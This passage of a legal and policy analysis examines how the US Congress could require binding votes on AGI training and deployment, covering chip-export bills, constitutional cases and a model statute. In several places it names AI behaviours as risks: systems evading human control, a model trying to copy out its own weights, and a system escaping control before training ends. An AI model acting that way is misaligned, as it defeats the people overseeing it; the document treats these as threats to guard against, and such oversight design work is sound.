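Mast's committee backed the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, while the administration was opening the Chinese market to Nvidia's H200 chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post criticizing the bill for limiting the President's authority over chip exports, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The activist Laura Loomer said the bill would give Congress "veto power" and let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, approve sales to China.

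Loomer's first claim exaggerated the change, because Trump could veto a congressional resolution blocking a licence. Her second claim was wrong, because the bill would let Congress block a licence but not grant one.

The H200 sales show what such a review might have added. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both companies as Chinese military companies. Mast released the licensing records in November.

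Under his bill, the Commerce Department would have had to notify committees before issuing covered licences. None of the chips had shipped by May, so a disapproval in the spring could still have stopped them. The department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers, so the number of votes would probably have been manageable. But Trump supported the sales, so Congress would have had to override his veto.

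H.R. 5022 would reverse that advantage by requiring an enacted approval, as the law does for exempted nuclear agreements. But it would cover every shipment to China, including shipments that few members oppose.

### From a review to a ban

Senators introduced their own version of the AI OVERWATCH Act on 30 April. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2026) lists two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. The Senate's defence bill included a version in July.

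Supporters wanted the measure in the defence bill because Congress passes one every year and a President has strong reasons to sign it. That route had failed the year before for the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. The Senate passed it in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House opposed it.

Nvidia and AMD tried to repeat that success. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* reported that they urged the administration to get the provisions removed or changed, arguing that broad limits would push China to develop its own chips faster.

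The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had not endorsed the measures but had helped draft them, and that the White House had added provisions on Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centres.

According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the relevant committee and party leaders had agreed by early December to put the AI OVERWATCH Act in the final defence package. Neither house had yet passed the package. By then the bill's main provision was a ban of at least 18 months on selling China any chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line. Lau and colleagues describe the ban in a revised draft as permanent.

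It was unclear whether the 30-day vote on individual licences had survived. A ban gives Congress more control over the chips it covers than that vote would, because Congress makes the decision in the statute and the President can license exceptions only if the statute lets him. But the H200, whose sales started the dispute, is a generation less advanced than Blackwell, and Congress might still have no vote on those sales if the ban replaced the review entirely.

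### The bills after the November election

Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors must introduce them again. In early December, H.R. 5022, the moratorium bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the FRONTIER Act were likely to lapse. Only the AI OVERWATCH Act had a clear route to enactment.

Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November. The revised bill would set a federal minimum for safeguards and generally let states enforce laws at least as protective, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Lau and colleagues add that it would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to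 the changes.

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They had not decided which committee would write AI legislation. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a Senate select committee and Senator Chris Van Hollen a joint House-Senate committee, but some incoming chairs feared losing influence over AI. Van Hollen then lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position on the joint committee.

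The new majorities are large enough to pass a disapproval resolution if fast-track rules prevent a filibuster. But to override Trump's veto if every member votes, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and, on the November count, as many as 31 House Republicans. They would need the same numbers to enact an approval requirement for AGI if he vetoed it.

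## Would a binding vote on AGI training and deployment be constitutional?

Congress could probably forbid anyone to train or deploy AGI without permission, and grant permission for one system at a time by joint resolution. Each permission would be a law, so the procedure would satisfy *Chadha*. The doubts are greatest for a military project, because a President might claim that his constitutional powers let him proceed without Congress, and it is unclear who could take him to court.

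### Four designs

| Design | Settled | Arguable or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by one house or a committee | Invalid | Little, unless the Supreme Court overrules *Chadha* |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | Valid in form, but the President can veto it | Whether a resolution against one company punishes it |
| Statutory ban, lifted case by case by joint resolution | Each permission is a law | Whether the ban binds a President who claims military powers; companies' free-speech claims |
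| Board with power to stop training | Congress cannot appoint the members; the President can fire members who regulate private parties | Whether voting rules can preserve some independence |

*Chadha* rules out a one-house or committee veto, whether over a company's model or a government project. A joint resolution of disapproval would be lawful, but the President could veto it, so Congress would need two thirds of each house to stop a project the President wanted.

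The third design gives Congress the most control. No law now forbids companies to train AGI, but Congress can forbid it under its power over interstate commerce, because developers buy chips and sell their models across state lines. The dispute over requiring congressional approval when agencies use powers they already hold would matter little here, because no agency has a general power to license training.

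### The President's case and Jackson's test

A President who objected to the ban would probably start with his role as commander in chief. He would argue that if AGI could decide a war, choosing when to build and use it is a military decision. According to the National Constitution Center, several Presidents have claimed on similar grounds that the War Powers Resolution is unconstitutional, and the executive made the same argument against other statutes after the September 11 attacks.

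The President would also argue that a vote by 535 members might expose secrets about what a system could do and how it was built. He would cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court said that the President's authority over classified information comes from the Constitution and does not depend on a grant from Congress. Lastly, he would argue that the officials running the project work for him, so Congress cannot direct them.

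Congress's best answer comes from a case about steel. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, wrote a separate opinion that courts still use to judge such claims. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

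1. **Congress has authorised the action.** The President's power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and whatever Congress can delegate.
2. **Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it.** The President must rely on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the two branches' authority may overlap.
3. **Congress has forbidden it.** The President has only his own powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject. He wins only if Congress had no right to legislate on the matter.

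A training run that Congress had approved would fall into the first category. A run that defied a ban would fall into the third, so the President would have to show that Congress has no power to regulate the building of AGI, even for the armed forces.

It would be hard to show that a binding vote on AGI intrudes on the President's power as commander in chief. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, provide a navy and make rules for both. Justice Jackson wrote that "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command", and that Congress may decide how the government buys military supplies. Training AGI for the armed forces is closer to developing a weapon than to commanding troops. Ronald Reagan accepted a similar restriction in 1982, when Congress barred the first flight of the MX missile until both houses had voted.

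Presidents sometimes win in the third category. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have Israel listed as their birthplace in their passports, because only the President can recognise foreign governments and their territory. No clause of the Constitution gives the President a similar exclusive power over developing weapons.

The President's objection would be stronger once a system was ready for use. Jackson would have given him "the widest latitude" in commanding force against the outside world. Congress could reasonably require a vote before the armed forces adopt an AGI system, but requiring another vote on each military operation that used it would interfere with command, and a court might well side with the President. His claim would be much weaker if he wanted to use the system on the domestic economy or on people in the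 United States, since Jackson denied that the commander in chief also commands the country's "industries and its inhabitants".

Secrecy is a reason to close some of the debate to the public, but it doesn't give the President a right to build the system. Even in *Egan*, the Supreme Court allowed for cases in which Congress "specifically has provided otherwise". Congress has regulated nuclear secrets by statute since 1946, and members routinely read classified material on arms sales and nuclear agreements before they vote.

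The argument about directing officials confuses supervision with legal authority. The President may supervise the people who carry out the law, but the law still determines what they may do. Even in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which greatly strengthened his control over agencies, the Supreme Court cited *Youngstown* as proof that he is "not all powerful".

A President who lost these arguments might claim an emergency, such as a rival country that was weeks from completing its own AGI. In 1942 Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that if it did not act against rising prices by 1 October, he would act himself, according to Justia's *Presidential Theory of the Commander-in-Chiefship in World War II*. Congress passed a law, so no court had to rule on his claim.

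Jackson rejected a general emergency power. He suspected that the framers left it out because such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", and he noted that German governments suspended constitutional rights more than 250 times in the thirteen years before Hitler ended those rights. Since the Civil War, the Supreme Court has accepted that a President may repel an attack without waiting for Congress. Treating a rival's training run as an attack would stretch that principle a long way, but no court has considered the question.

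### A project begun without a statute

A President might start a national AGI project before Congress passed any law about it, using existing research funds and contracts with willing companies. He would say that Congress had authorised the work by appropriating money for military research, which would put the project in Jackson's first category. If a court disagreed, the project would probably fall into the second.

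Truman was in a worse position because Congress had refused in 1947 to authorise seizures as a way of settling labour disputes. Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress* explains that the majority in the steel case relied partly on that refusal. Jackson also identified three statutory policies that Truman had bypassed. Congress has told the Pentagon to study AGI and write standards for its models, but it has neither approved nor refused a national project. Truman also took private property, whereas a project that paid willing contractors would not. A President who seized a laboratory's chips or data centres without statutory authority would repeat Truman's mistake.

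Such a project is therefore probably lawful if its funding is lawful. Jackson warned that when Congress is passive it may "enable, if not invite" a President to act alone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President’s Article II Foreign Policy Authorities*, how strictly a court examines a President's action depends on whether Congress has authorised, ignored or prohibited it. Congress could move a running project into the prohibited category by enacting a ban, but the President could veto the bill. If a ban were already law when the project started, Congress would not have to pass one then and risk a veto.

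### A vote on one company's model

Private laboratories cannot invoke the commander-in-chief power, but they have constitutional rights. Their first objection would be that Congress was judging a single company's case, as Justice Powell thought the House had judged Chadha's. A vote by both houses that is presented to the President avoids the defect on which the majority ruled, but it doesn't fully answer Powell's concern, because the company might still get no hearing and no decision under fixed standards.

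Powell drew a distinction that would help defend an approval procedure. In a footnote to his opinion (copy in the Reagan Library's *JGR/Chadha (2 of 9)*), he wrote that Congress may admit individual foreigners by special acts, but that it doesn't follow that Congress may decide a particular person has no right to remain. Under the third design, Congress would set one rule for everyone and then make exceptions, whereas a disapproval resolution would place a burden on one company and not on its competitors.

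The same difference matters under the ban on bills of attainder. The pay clause in *Lovett* violated that ban because Congress had meant to punish the three officials for their supposed disloyalty. But naming someone in a law does not by itself make it an attainder. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Court upheld a law that took control of Richard Nixon's presidential papers and tapes. The Court asked whether the burden resembled historical punishments, whether it served a purpose other than punishment, and whether the record showed that Congress meant to punish him. It called Nixon "a legitimate class of one" because he was the only former President whose papers were neither in a public archive nor bound for one.

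Technology companies have lost similar claims. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a ban on federal use of software from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company. In 2024 it upheld a law that named TikTok and required its Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. In both cases the court found that Congress was protecting national security. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the attainder clause protects companies.

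A disapproval resolution against a laboratory would therefore probably survive a bill of attainder challenge if the record dealt with the model's dangers. A court would be more likely to strike it down if members said they wanted to punish the company for its politics. An approval procedure is safer still. If Congress fails to pass a resolution, it has made no new law about the company that a court could hold to be a bill of attainder. The company could challenge the original ban, but that ban would apply to all developers.

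Due process generally does not entitle people to an individual hearing before a legislature passes a general law. They have a better claim when the government takes something they already have. A company that never had permission to train would struggle to show such a loss, but one that had lawfully spent billions on a finished model could argue that a ban on releasing it destroyed its property. Congress would reduce the risk of such a claim by requiring the first vote before training began and warning companies that permission to train did not guarantee permission to deploy.

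Free speech may be the companies' best argument. Some courts have treated computer code as speech, and a company could argue that a model's answers are also speech. When the government requires a licence to speak, courts usually insist on clear standards and a prompt decision, so that officials cannot suppress views they dislike. Under a binding vote, Congress would not have to meet any standards or even reach a decision.

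Supporters of such a vote could reply that a threshold based on computing power or dangerous abilities has nothing to do with the views in a model's output. In January 2025, the Supreme Court assumed that the TikTok law affected speech but unanimously upheld it because of the data that China might collect. That reasoning would support a ban on training, which takes place before anyone uses the model to communicate. A vote on releasing a chatbot would be easier to challenge, particularly if Congress approved one company's model and ignored an equally safe one from a company it disliked. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either kind of restriction.

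### Can a board hold the power to stop training?

A specialised board could examine technical evidence and decide faster than Congress. But Congress cannot choose the board's members if they can stop a project or give a company binding orders. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that people with such powers are officers of the United States, whom the President, a court or the head of a department must appoint. The airports cases show that Congress cannot avoid this rule by putting its own members on the board or controlling the list of candidates.

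Until 2026, Congress might have protected the board by limiting the President's power to fire its members. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the President remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Donald Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without alleging any of these. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for him 6–3 and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's*.

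Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. A board that licensed AGI companies would plainly do this. A board that reviewed only the government's own project would regulate no private parties, but it would give orders to executive officials, so the President's claim to control it seems at least as strong. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, listed nuclear energy among the subjects that Congress had tried to keep at a distance from party politics. Supporters of an AGI board would make the same argument, which the Court has now rejected.

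The Federal Reserve is an exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld for-cause removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". That reasoning would probably not help an AGI board, which could not trace its history to the national banks of the early republic.

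Congress can still write rules about how a board acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority vote, and requiring Senate confirmation of members. These rules would matter most if training were unlawful without the board's permission. A President could fire members who refused permission, but the remaining members could not grant it without a quorum, and he would need the Senate's consent to appoint regular replacements. If training were lawful until the board objected, he could fire the members and let the project continue.

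Congress could also keep a board that only investigates. Under *Slaughter*, Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, as long as they do not exercise executive power. Such a board could inspect a project and advise members before they voted. The President cannot fire members of Congress, so *Slaughter* has made a congressional vote more valuable to anyone who wants a check outside his control.

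### Who could take the President to court?

If Congress banned AGI training and the President began it anyway, individual members of Congress probably could not sue. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members challenged a law that let the President cancel particular spending items. The law expressly allowed members to sue, but the Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because their claimed loss of power was abstract and fell on all members alike. A year later, the Court struck down the same law in a case brought by New York City and others who had lost money or benefits.

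*Raines* left limited room for legislators to sue when their votes were enough to defeat a measure that took effect anyway. Members who had voted down an AGI project could make that argument if the project went ahead. Some members tried a similar argument in 1999, after a measure authorising the air campaign over Kosovo failed in the House on a 213 to 213 tie and Bill Clinton continued the bombing. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed their case, *Campbell v. Clinton*, partly because Congress could still have cut off the money or passed a law against the campaign.

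A whole house of Congress has a better claim to sue. In 2020 the same appeals court let the House sue over the money Trump had moved to the border wall, because spending without an appropriation would deprive the House of its vote. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside the next year after the case became moot. In 2015 the Court let Arizona's two legislative houses sue together over a loss of their power, but it warned that a suit by Congress against the President would raise different concerns. The strongest congressional plaintiff would therefore be both houses acting together, though nobody knows whether that would be enough.

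Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have been injured themselves. A general fear that AGI might harm everyone would probably not qualify. Residents might have standing if a data centre brought noise or pollution to their neighbourhood, as the airport's neighbours did in Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise. A laboratory might also have standing if it obeyed the law while the government helped its competitor break it. A company that Congress had refused permission could easily show an injury, so courts would probably hear objections to the law sooner than complaints that the President had ignored it.

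Secrecy would make enforcement harder. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups could not challenge a surveillance programme because they could not prove that it would intercept their communications. Even a plaintiff who knew about a secret training run might lose if the government used the state secrets privilege to keep the evidence out of court.

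Criminal penalties do not require a plaintiff, but the President controls prosecutions and can grant pardons, which also weakens the criminal penalties in the Antideficiency Act. He would also be largely protected by *Trump v. United States* (2024), which gave former Presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for exercising their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. That immunity does not extend to engineers, company executives or the officials who sign contracts, so a later administration could charge any of them he had not pardoned.

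## How would a statute giving Congress that vote work?

The statute would ban the most advanced AI training and use by default, then lift the ban one decision at a time. A step that met listed safety criteria could go ahead after 30 days unless Congress enacted a disapproval. A riskier step would need an enacted approval. The author assembled the model statute below mostly from devices that legislatures already use. No member of Congress has introduced it.

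Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that Congress empower a board of technical experts to approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for existing systems. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which drew on interviews with over 100 specialists, examines how the government could secure a national AGI project and how the project might fail. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively prefers a project shared between countries, though its author worries about bureaucracy and poor decisions.

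Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a President can probably fire the members of a board like Hastings-Woodhouse's. The model statute therefore has the experts examine each proposal and leaves the hardest decisions to Congress.

### Which decisions need permission?

"AGI" makes a poor legal trigger because nobody can be sure before training whether a system will match people at most work. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the same problem. It defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

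The model statute uses two triggers instead. The first is the computing power used in training, which an inspector can estimate in advance. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill, generally covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Modern Action, and Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI used the same figure for reporting. Drafters should set the threshold just above the largest run completed when the law passes, so that each covered run is a new step in scale. The second trigger is a listed ability, such as evading human control or doing AI research with little supervision. It would cover a smaller system that turned out to be dangerous.

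Either trigger will need updating. Under the Senate bill, the Energy Secretary may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. The model statute copies that rule so that the executive cannot avoid the vote by changing the definition.

Four decisions need permission:

- starting or resuming a covered training run;
- using the system inside the project, beyond the tests that the training permission allows;
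- deploying it to outside users, including the armed forces;
- transferring its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to anyone outside the project.

A law that covered only the release of a model would miss much of the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that spies could steal the weights of a model in internal use, or its developers could misuse it. A powerful enough system might also escape control before its training is finished.

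Separate votes make sense only if projects involve separate decisions. OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 suggests that they do. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, it paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Managers had identified that run in advance and could keep it from starting, so a statute could have made them wait for a vote. But this is one company's account of one large run. Smaller updates to a model have no clear boundaries between them, so a statute would have to add them together.

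Engineers might be less willing to stop a run and investigate a problem if they needed permission to resume, so the model statute lets a project resume after an ordinary pause without new permission. But a listed incident suspends the permission automatically, even if the project does not pause, so managers cannot keep the permission by ignoring the problem. U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), has a usable list of incidents, including theft of model weights and a model's attempt to copy them out.

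### The ban and the two ways to lift it

The central clause would forbid any person, including federal officials, from taking any of the four steps unless the statute or a later joint resolution authorised it. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), construction could resume only after a later law "expressly terminates" the moratorium. The model statute needs a similar phrase, because otherwise a President might claim that Congress had approved a training run by funding data centres.

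Like Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the statute has two defaults. A proposal follows the disapproval procedure if it meets all six of these criteria:

1. The run uses no more than four times the computing power of the largest run Congress has approved.
2. Testers who do not answer to the project's managers have checked for each listed ability and found that the safeguards work.
3. Staff have shown in drills that they can stop the run and shut the system down.
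4. The project's security has withstood a test attack on the weights.
5. A person approves every change the system makes to its own training or to a successor's.
6. The project has resolved every earlier incident.

The multiple of four is a judgment, but it has some basis in industry practice. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of "effective compute", which also counts improvements in method. Anthropic's called for them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

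The President should not decide alone whether his own project meets the criteria. Because the administration found that it had met every condition for the Saudi nuclear agreement, opponents needed two thirds of each house to block it. The model statute requires a written finding from a Senate-confirmed technical board. If the board refuses, or lacks a quorum because the President has fired its members, the proposal needs Congress's approval. The President could still appoint compliant members if the Senate confirmed them.

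| Decision | Board finds all six criteria met | Board does not |
|---|---|---|
| A project's first covered run | Approval | Approval |
| Later training runs | Disapproval | Approval |
| Internal use | Disapproval | Approval |
| Outside deployment, with the weights kept inside | Disapproval | Approval |
| Transfer of weights | Approval | Approval |

A first run always needs approval because Congress has no earlier run to compare it with. A transfer of weights also always needs approval because nobody can reliably recall weights after someone else has copied them. A developer can, however, withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

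### What Congress receives, and how long it has

Gillibrand's bill would require the Defense Secretary to notify the Armed Services Committees at least 15 days before the first use of a new category of high-risk military AI, but it would not give Congress a vote. The notice would describe the system, its mission, the tests and safeguards, and the people accountable for it.

The model statute requires those items and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable. It also requires the maximum computing power, the board's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and any written dissent from the project's staff. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the people who estimate the risks not also manage them.

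A committee cannot lawfully stop the clock by declaring a submission incomplete, since that would be a committee veto. On the disapproval track, the board must therefore certify that the submission is complete before the clock starts. On the approval track, members who are dissatisfied with a submission can vote no.

Congress gets 30 calendar days to vote. The chip-export bill has the same period but doubles it during the summer recess, according to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). The model statute also doubles it for proposals that arrive in the two months before a federal election, when members are away campaigning. The statute fixes these dates in advance, so neither house can lengthen the wait by its own vote.

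The same fast-track rules apply in both houses. A clerk introduces the resolution automatically, and committees lose control of it after ten days. Any member can then call it up, debate lasts no more than ten hours, and the second house votes on the first house's text. The House needs these rules as much as the Senate does, because its leaders were able to keep disapproval resolutions on arms sales and nuclear agreements from reaching the floor.

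Because members cannot amend the resolution, they cannot attach conditions the way Congress did with the nuclear agreement with China in 1985. But the President can submit a narrower request at any time, so opponents can tell him what would win their votes.

The rules also remove the filibuster, so members who fear that Congress would defer to the President could require three fifths of the Senate to approve a project. The model statute doesn't require this, because a President blocked by a minority of senators would have more reason to evade the law.

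### Money, emergencies and penalties

The funding lock bars officials from using federal money "available under this or any other Act" for the computing power, electricity or staff time of an unauthorised step. It also covers gifts and unspent balances from earlier years. The resolution approving the step also lifts the lock, so Congress does not need a second vote, which it did need for the MX missile. The money for the run still has to come from an appropriation.

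**Emergency exception.** The President may use an existing system without the usual review for 14 days if it is needed to stop an armed attack or cyberattack already under way. This permission expires after 14 days unless Congress enacts an approval, and the President cannot renew it for the same attack. Similarly, Germany must end an urgent deployment if its parliament refuses consent.

The exception does not cover training or transfers of weights. A large training run usually takes too long to help in a two-week emergency, and a transfer would outlast the emergency. Khawam similarly defends the chip bill's lack of a waiver, because he sees no plausible emergency that would require selling advanced chips to an adversary. Gillibrand's looser bill would let the Secretary notify Congress up to 48 hours after deployment in "extraordinary circumstances", which it does not define, and the deployment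 would not expire.

Under the statute's fallback clause, the ban stays in force if a court strikes down the review procedures, and only an ordinary law can lift it. If a court holds that the ban cannot bind the President in some military matter, the funding lock and the ban on private companies stay in force. The 1986 airports statute had only the first of these protections.

**Penalties.** The 2025 Senate bill would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to Modern Action. At that minimum, a 100-day run would cost $100 million in fines, which a company spending billions on AI might accept. The model statute sets the fine at three times the cost of the computing power used.

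Executives and officials who knowingly break the ban could also go to prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act provides for up to 20 years. A shorter term would probably deter most employees, especially if prosecutors had ten years to bring charges, which is longer than a two-term President serves. Because a President could still pardon offenders, the statute also protects whistleblowers and lets a court order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model.

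**Sunset.** An expiry date on the whole statute would end the ban and reward developers for waiting. The model statute instead makes each permission expire after twelve months. The disapproval track ends after three years unless Congress renews it. Without renewal, every covered decision needs approval. This gives the executive and the companies a reason to help Congress update the six criteria. Khawam warns that a statutory ban can survive through inertia after the reasons for it have gone, and Congress would create that problem if it neglected the renewal.

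### One training run under two laws

Suppose the President proposes a large run on 12 April 2027, and 258 representatives and 56 senators oppose it. Those numbers roughly match the new Democratic majorities, though a real vote on AI might not follow party lines. Assume that every member votes, nobody changes sides, and both houses are in session.

| Date in 2027 | 30-day disapproval law | Approval law |
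|---|---|---|
| 12 April | President reports the run | President requests approval |
| 22 April | Committees lose control of the resolution | Committees lose control of the resolution |
| 27 April | Senate votes 56–44 to disapprove | Senate votes 56–44 against approval |
| 29 April | House votes 258–177 to disapprove | House need not vote |
| 30 April | Congress sends the resolution to the President | No permission |
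| 12 May | President vetoes it on the last day allowed | No permission |
| 13 May | **Run starts** | **Run remains illegal** |
| 18 May | Senate override fails, 56–44 | President can submit a narrower plan |

Under the disapproval law, opponents need 11 more senators and 32 more representatives to override the veto. Under the approval law, the President needs 41 more representatives and, if the Vice President breaks the tie, six more senators.

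Delay helps the President under the disapproval law. In the example, he takes the full ten days, excluding Sundays, to veto the resolution, so the run can start before either house votes on an override. He could also report the run just before a recess or classify so much that members hesitate to debate it. Vetoing the resolution would do him some political harm. Donald Trump told Politico after the 2026 election that he didn't want to spend two years "vetoing everything", according to KSL's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*, but he threatened to use the veto in the same interview.

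Under the approval law, delay helps the opponents, so a determined President would try to avoid the procedure. He might describe the run as an update to an approved model, press the board to move the run to the disapproval track, or claim that his military powers let him ignore the ban. The law is weakest at those points, so the inspectors and the funding lock matter more than the voting rules.

### Can Congress keep up?

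Epoch AI, a research group, scores models on an index of their abilities. From February 2024 to June 2026, a model held first place for a median of about seven weeks.

A 30-day review would take up about three fifths of the typical lead. A 60-day review would outlast it by 11 days, and a 90-day review would last almost twice as long. On this evidence, the nuclear law's 90 days would be too slow for routine AI decisions, and even 30 days would be a significant delay.

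The comparison exaggerates the delay before training. A project needs time to obtain chips and prepare data anyway, and it can submit its plan during that time. The wait hurts more after training, when the model is ready for use and a competitor may overtake it.

Separate 30-day reviews for training, internal use and deployment would also keep one model under review for 90 days. Congress could reduce the total by authorising stages in advance. A single resolution could permit a training run up to a stated size, followed by limited internal use if the system passed named tests. The project would then face one 30-day review before training and another before deployment, and the first could overlap with preparations for the run.

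The drawback is that members approve internal use before they have seen the system. The model statute allows this early approval for work under close supervision, but not for deployment, transfers of weights or letting the system direct AI research. Members should vote on those when they know most about what the system can do.

### Voting on secrets

Much of a submission would be secret, because details of a system's abilities or security could help spies. Congress already has ways to handle secret material. Its annual intelligence laws refer to a classified schedule of spending, which members can read in a secure room. Either house can also meet in closed session, as the House did in March 2008 to debate a surveillance bill. Members can read classified material without a security clearance, but their staff need one.

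Under the model statute, the approval resolution is public but refers to a classified annex that every member may read. Each house can debate the annex in closed session and must then vote in public, with each member's name recorded.

Under this arrangement, voters can see how a member voted but can't judge whether the vote was sensible. Senator Merkley had this problem with the Saudi side letters, which he had read but could not discuss. Because of the secrecy, most members also depend on a few colleagues whose staff can study the annex, and the executive decides what to classify.

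A public summary would lessen this drawback. It would state the run's purpose and approximate size, which criteria the project had met, and how the board had voted. The statute would also require the government to publish the annex after five years, except for passages that could still help someone build or steal a dangerous system. Voters could then judge the decision, though perhaps too late to affect it.

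### Practical objections

An American statute does not bind China, so rivals will not wait for Congress to vote, and a month's delay could matter in a close race. A 2024 bill in Congress reflected this tension, stating that the government should both address extreme AI risks and help the domestic industry stay ahead of foreign adversaries.

A President with good evidence that a rival was close would have a strong argument for approval, and Congress can act before the deadline. It approved the nuclear agreement with India in four weeks. The safety criteria can also protect a lead, since a rival could close the gap by stealing the weights. Still, if a rival were a few weeks behind and Congress refused approval, the United States might lose its lead, and members would have to decide whether the danger of the system justified that risk.

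Few members of Congress have the expertise to judge a safety case on their own, and Khawam thinks 30 days is too short to assess even a complicated arms sale. The model statute would give cleared committee staff regular reports throughout the project, which are meant to reproduce the informal talks that precede an arms-sale notice. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reports at fixed intervals, each time computing power increases by a set amount, and whenever a listed ability appears.

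Experts can estimate the chance of a disaster, but whether the benefits justify that chance is a political judgment, which members of Congress are elected to make. The objection is stronger if the board is divided, because members cannot tell which experts are right and may follow their party instead.

The votes are likely to become routine if Congress has to vote often. British and European legislators reject very few of the measures they review, and the House voted against Chadha without seeing the text of the resolution. The model statute limits the number of votes by setting a high threshold and sending lower-risk steps to the disapproval track. If a national project trained two major models a year and Congress authorised each in stages, members would cast at most four approval votes a year, apart from those on transfers and emergencies. Even a routine vote would require the project to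 write down its safety case and would record how each member voted.

**Developers will split or relabel their runs.** A company could train a model in several parts, each below the threshold, or call the last part "fine-tuning". The model statute adds up all the computing power used for one system, including later training and work by related companies. The data-centre moratorium bill has suitable wording, which treats sites as one facility if they are connected and under common control. The bill would also let the Energy Secretary issue subpoenas and conduct inspections.

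The chip bill addresses a similar trick. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall just below an earlier export limit. The version of the bill that Khawam describes bans new chips at a lower level of performance than existing ones, so designing a new chip just below the main limit would no longer avoid the ban. The model statute requires developers to report any run above half the threshold, so inspectors would know where to look for split runs.

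Inspectors can find large data centres by their electricity use and chip purchases, but they would struggle to detect a method that produced a dangerous system with little computing power. The listed abilities are meant to help identify such a system, but they work only if someone tests the system and reports the result.
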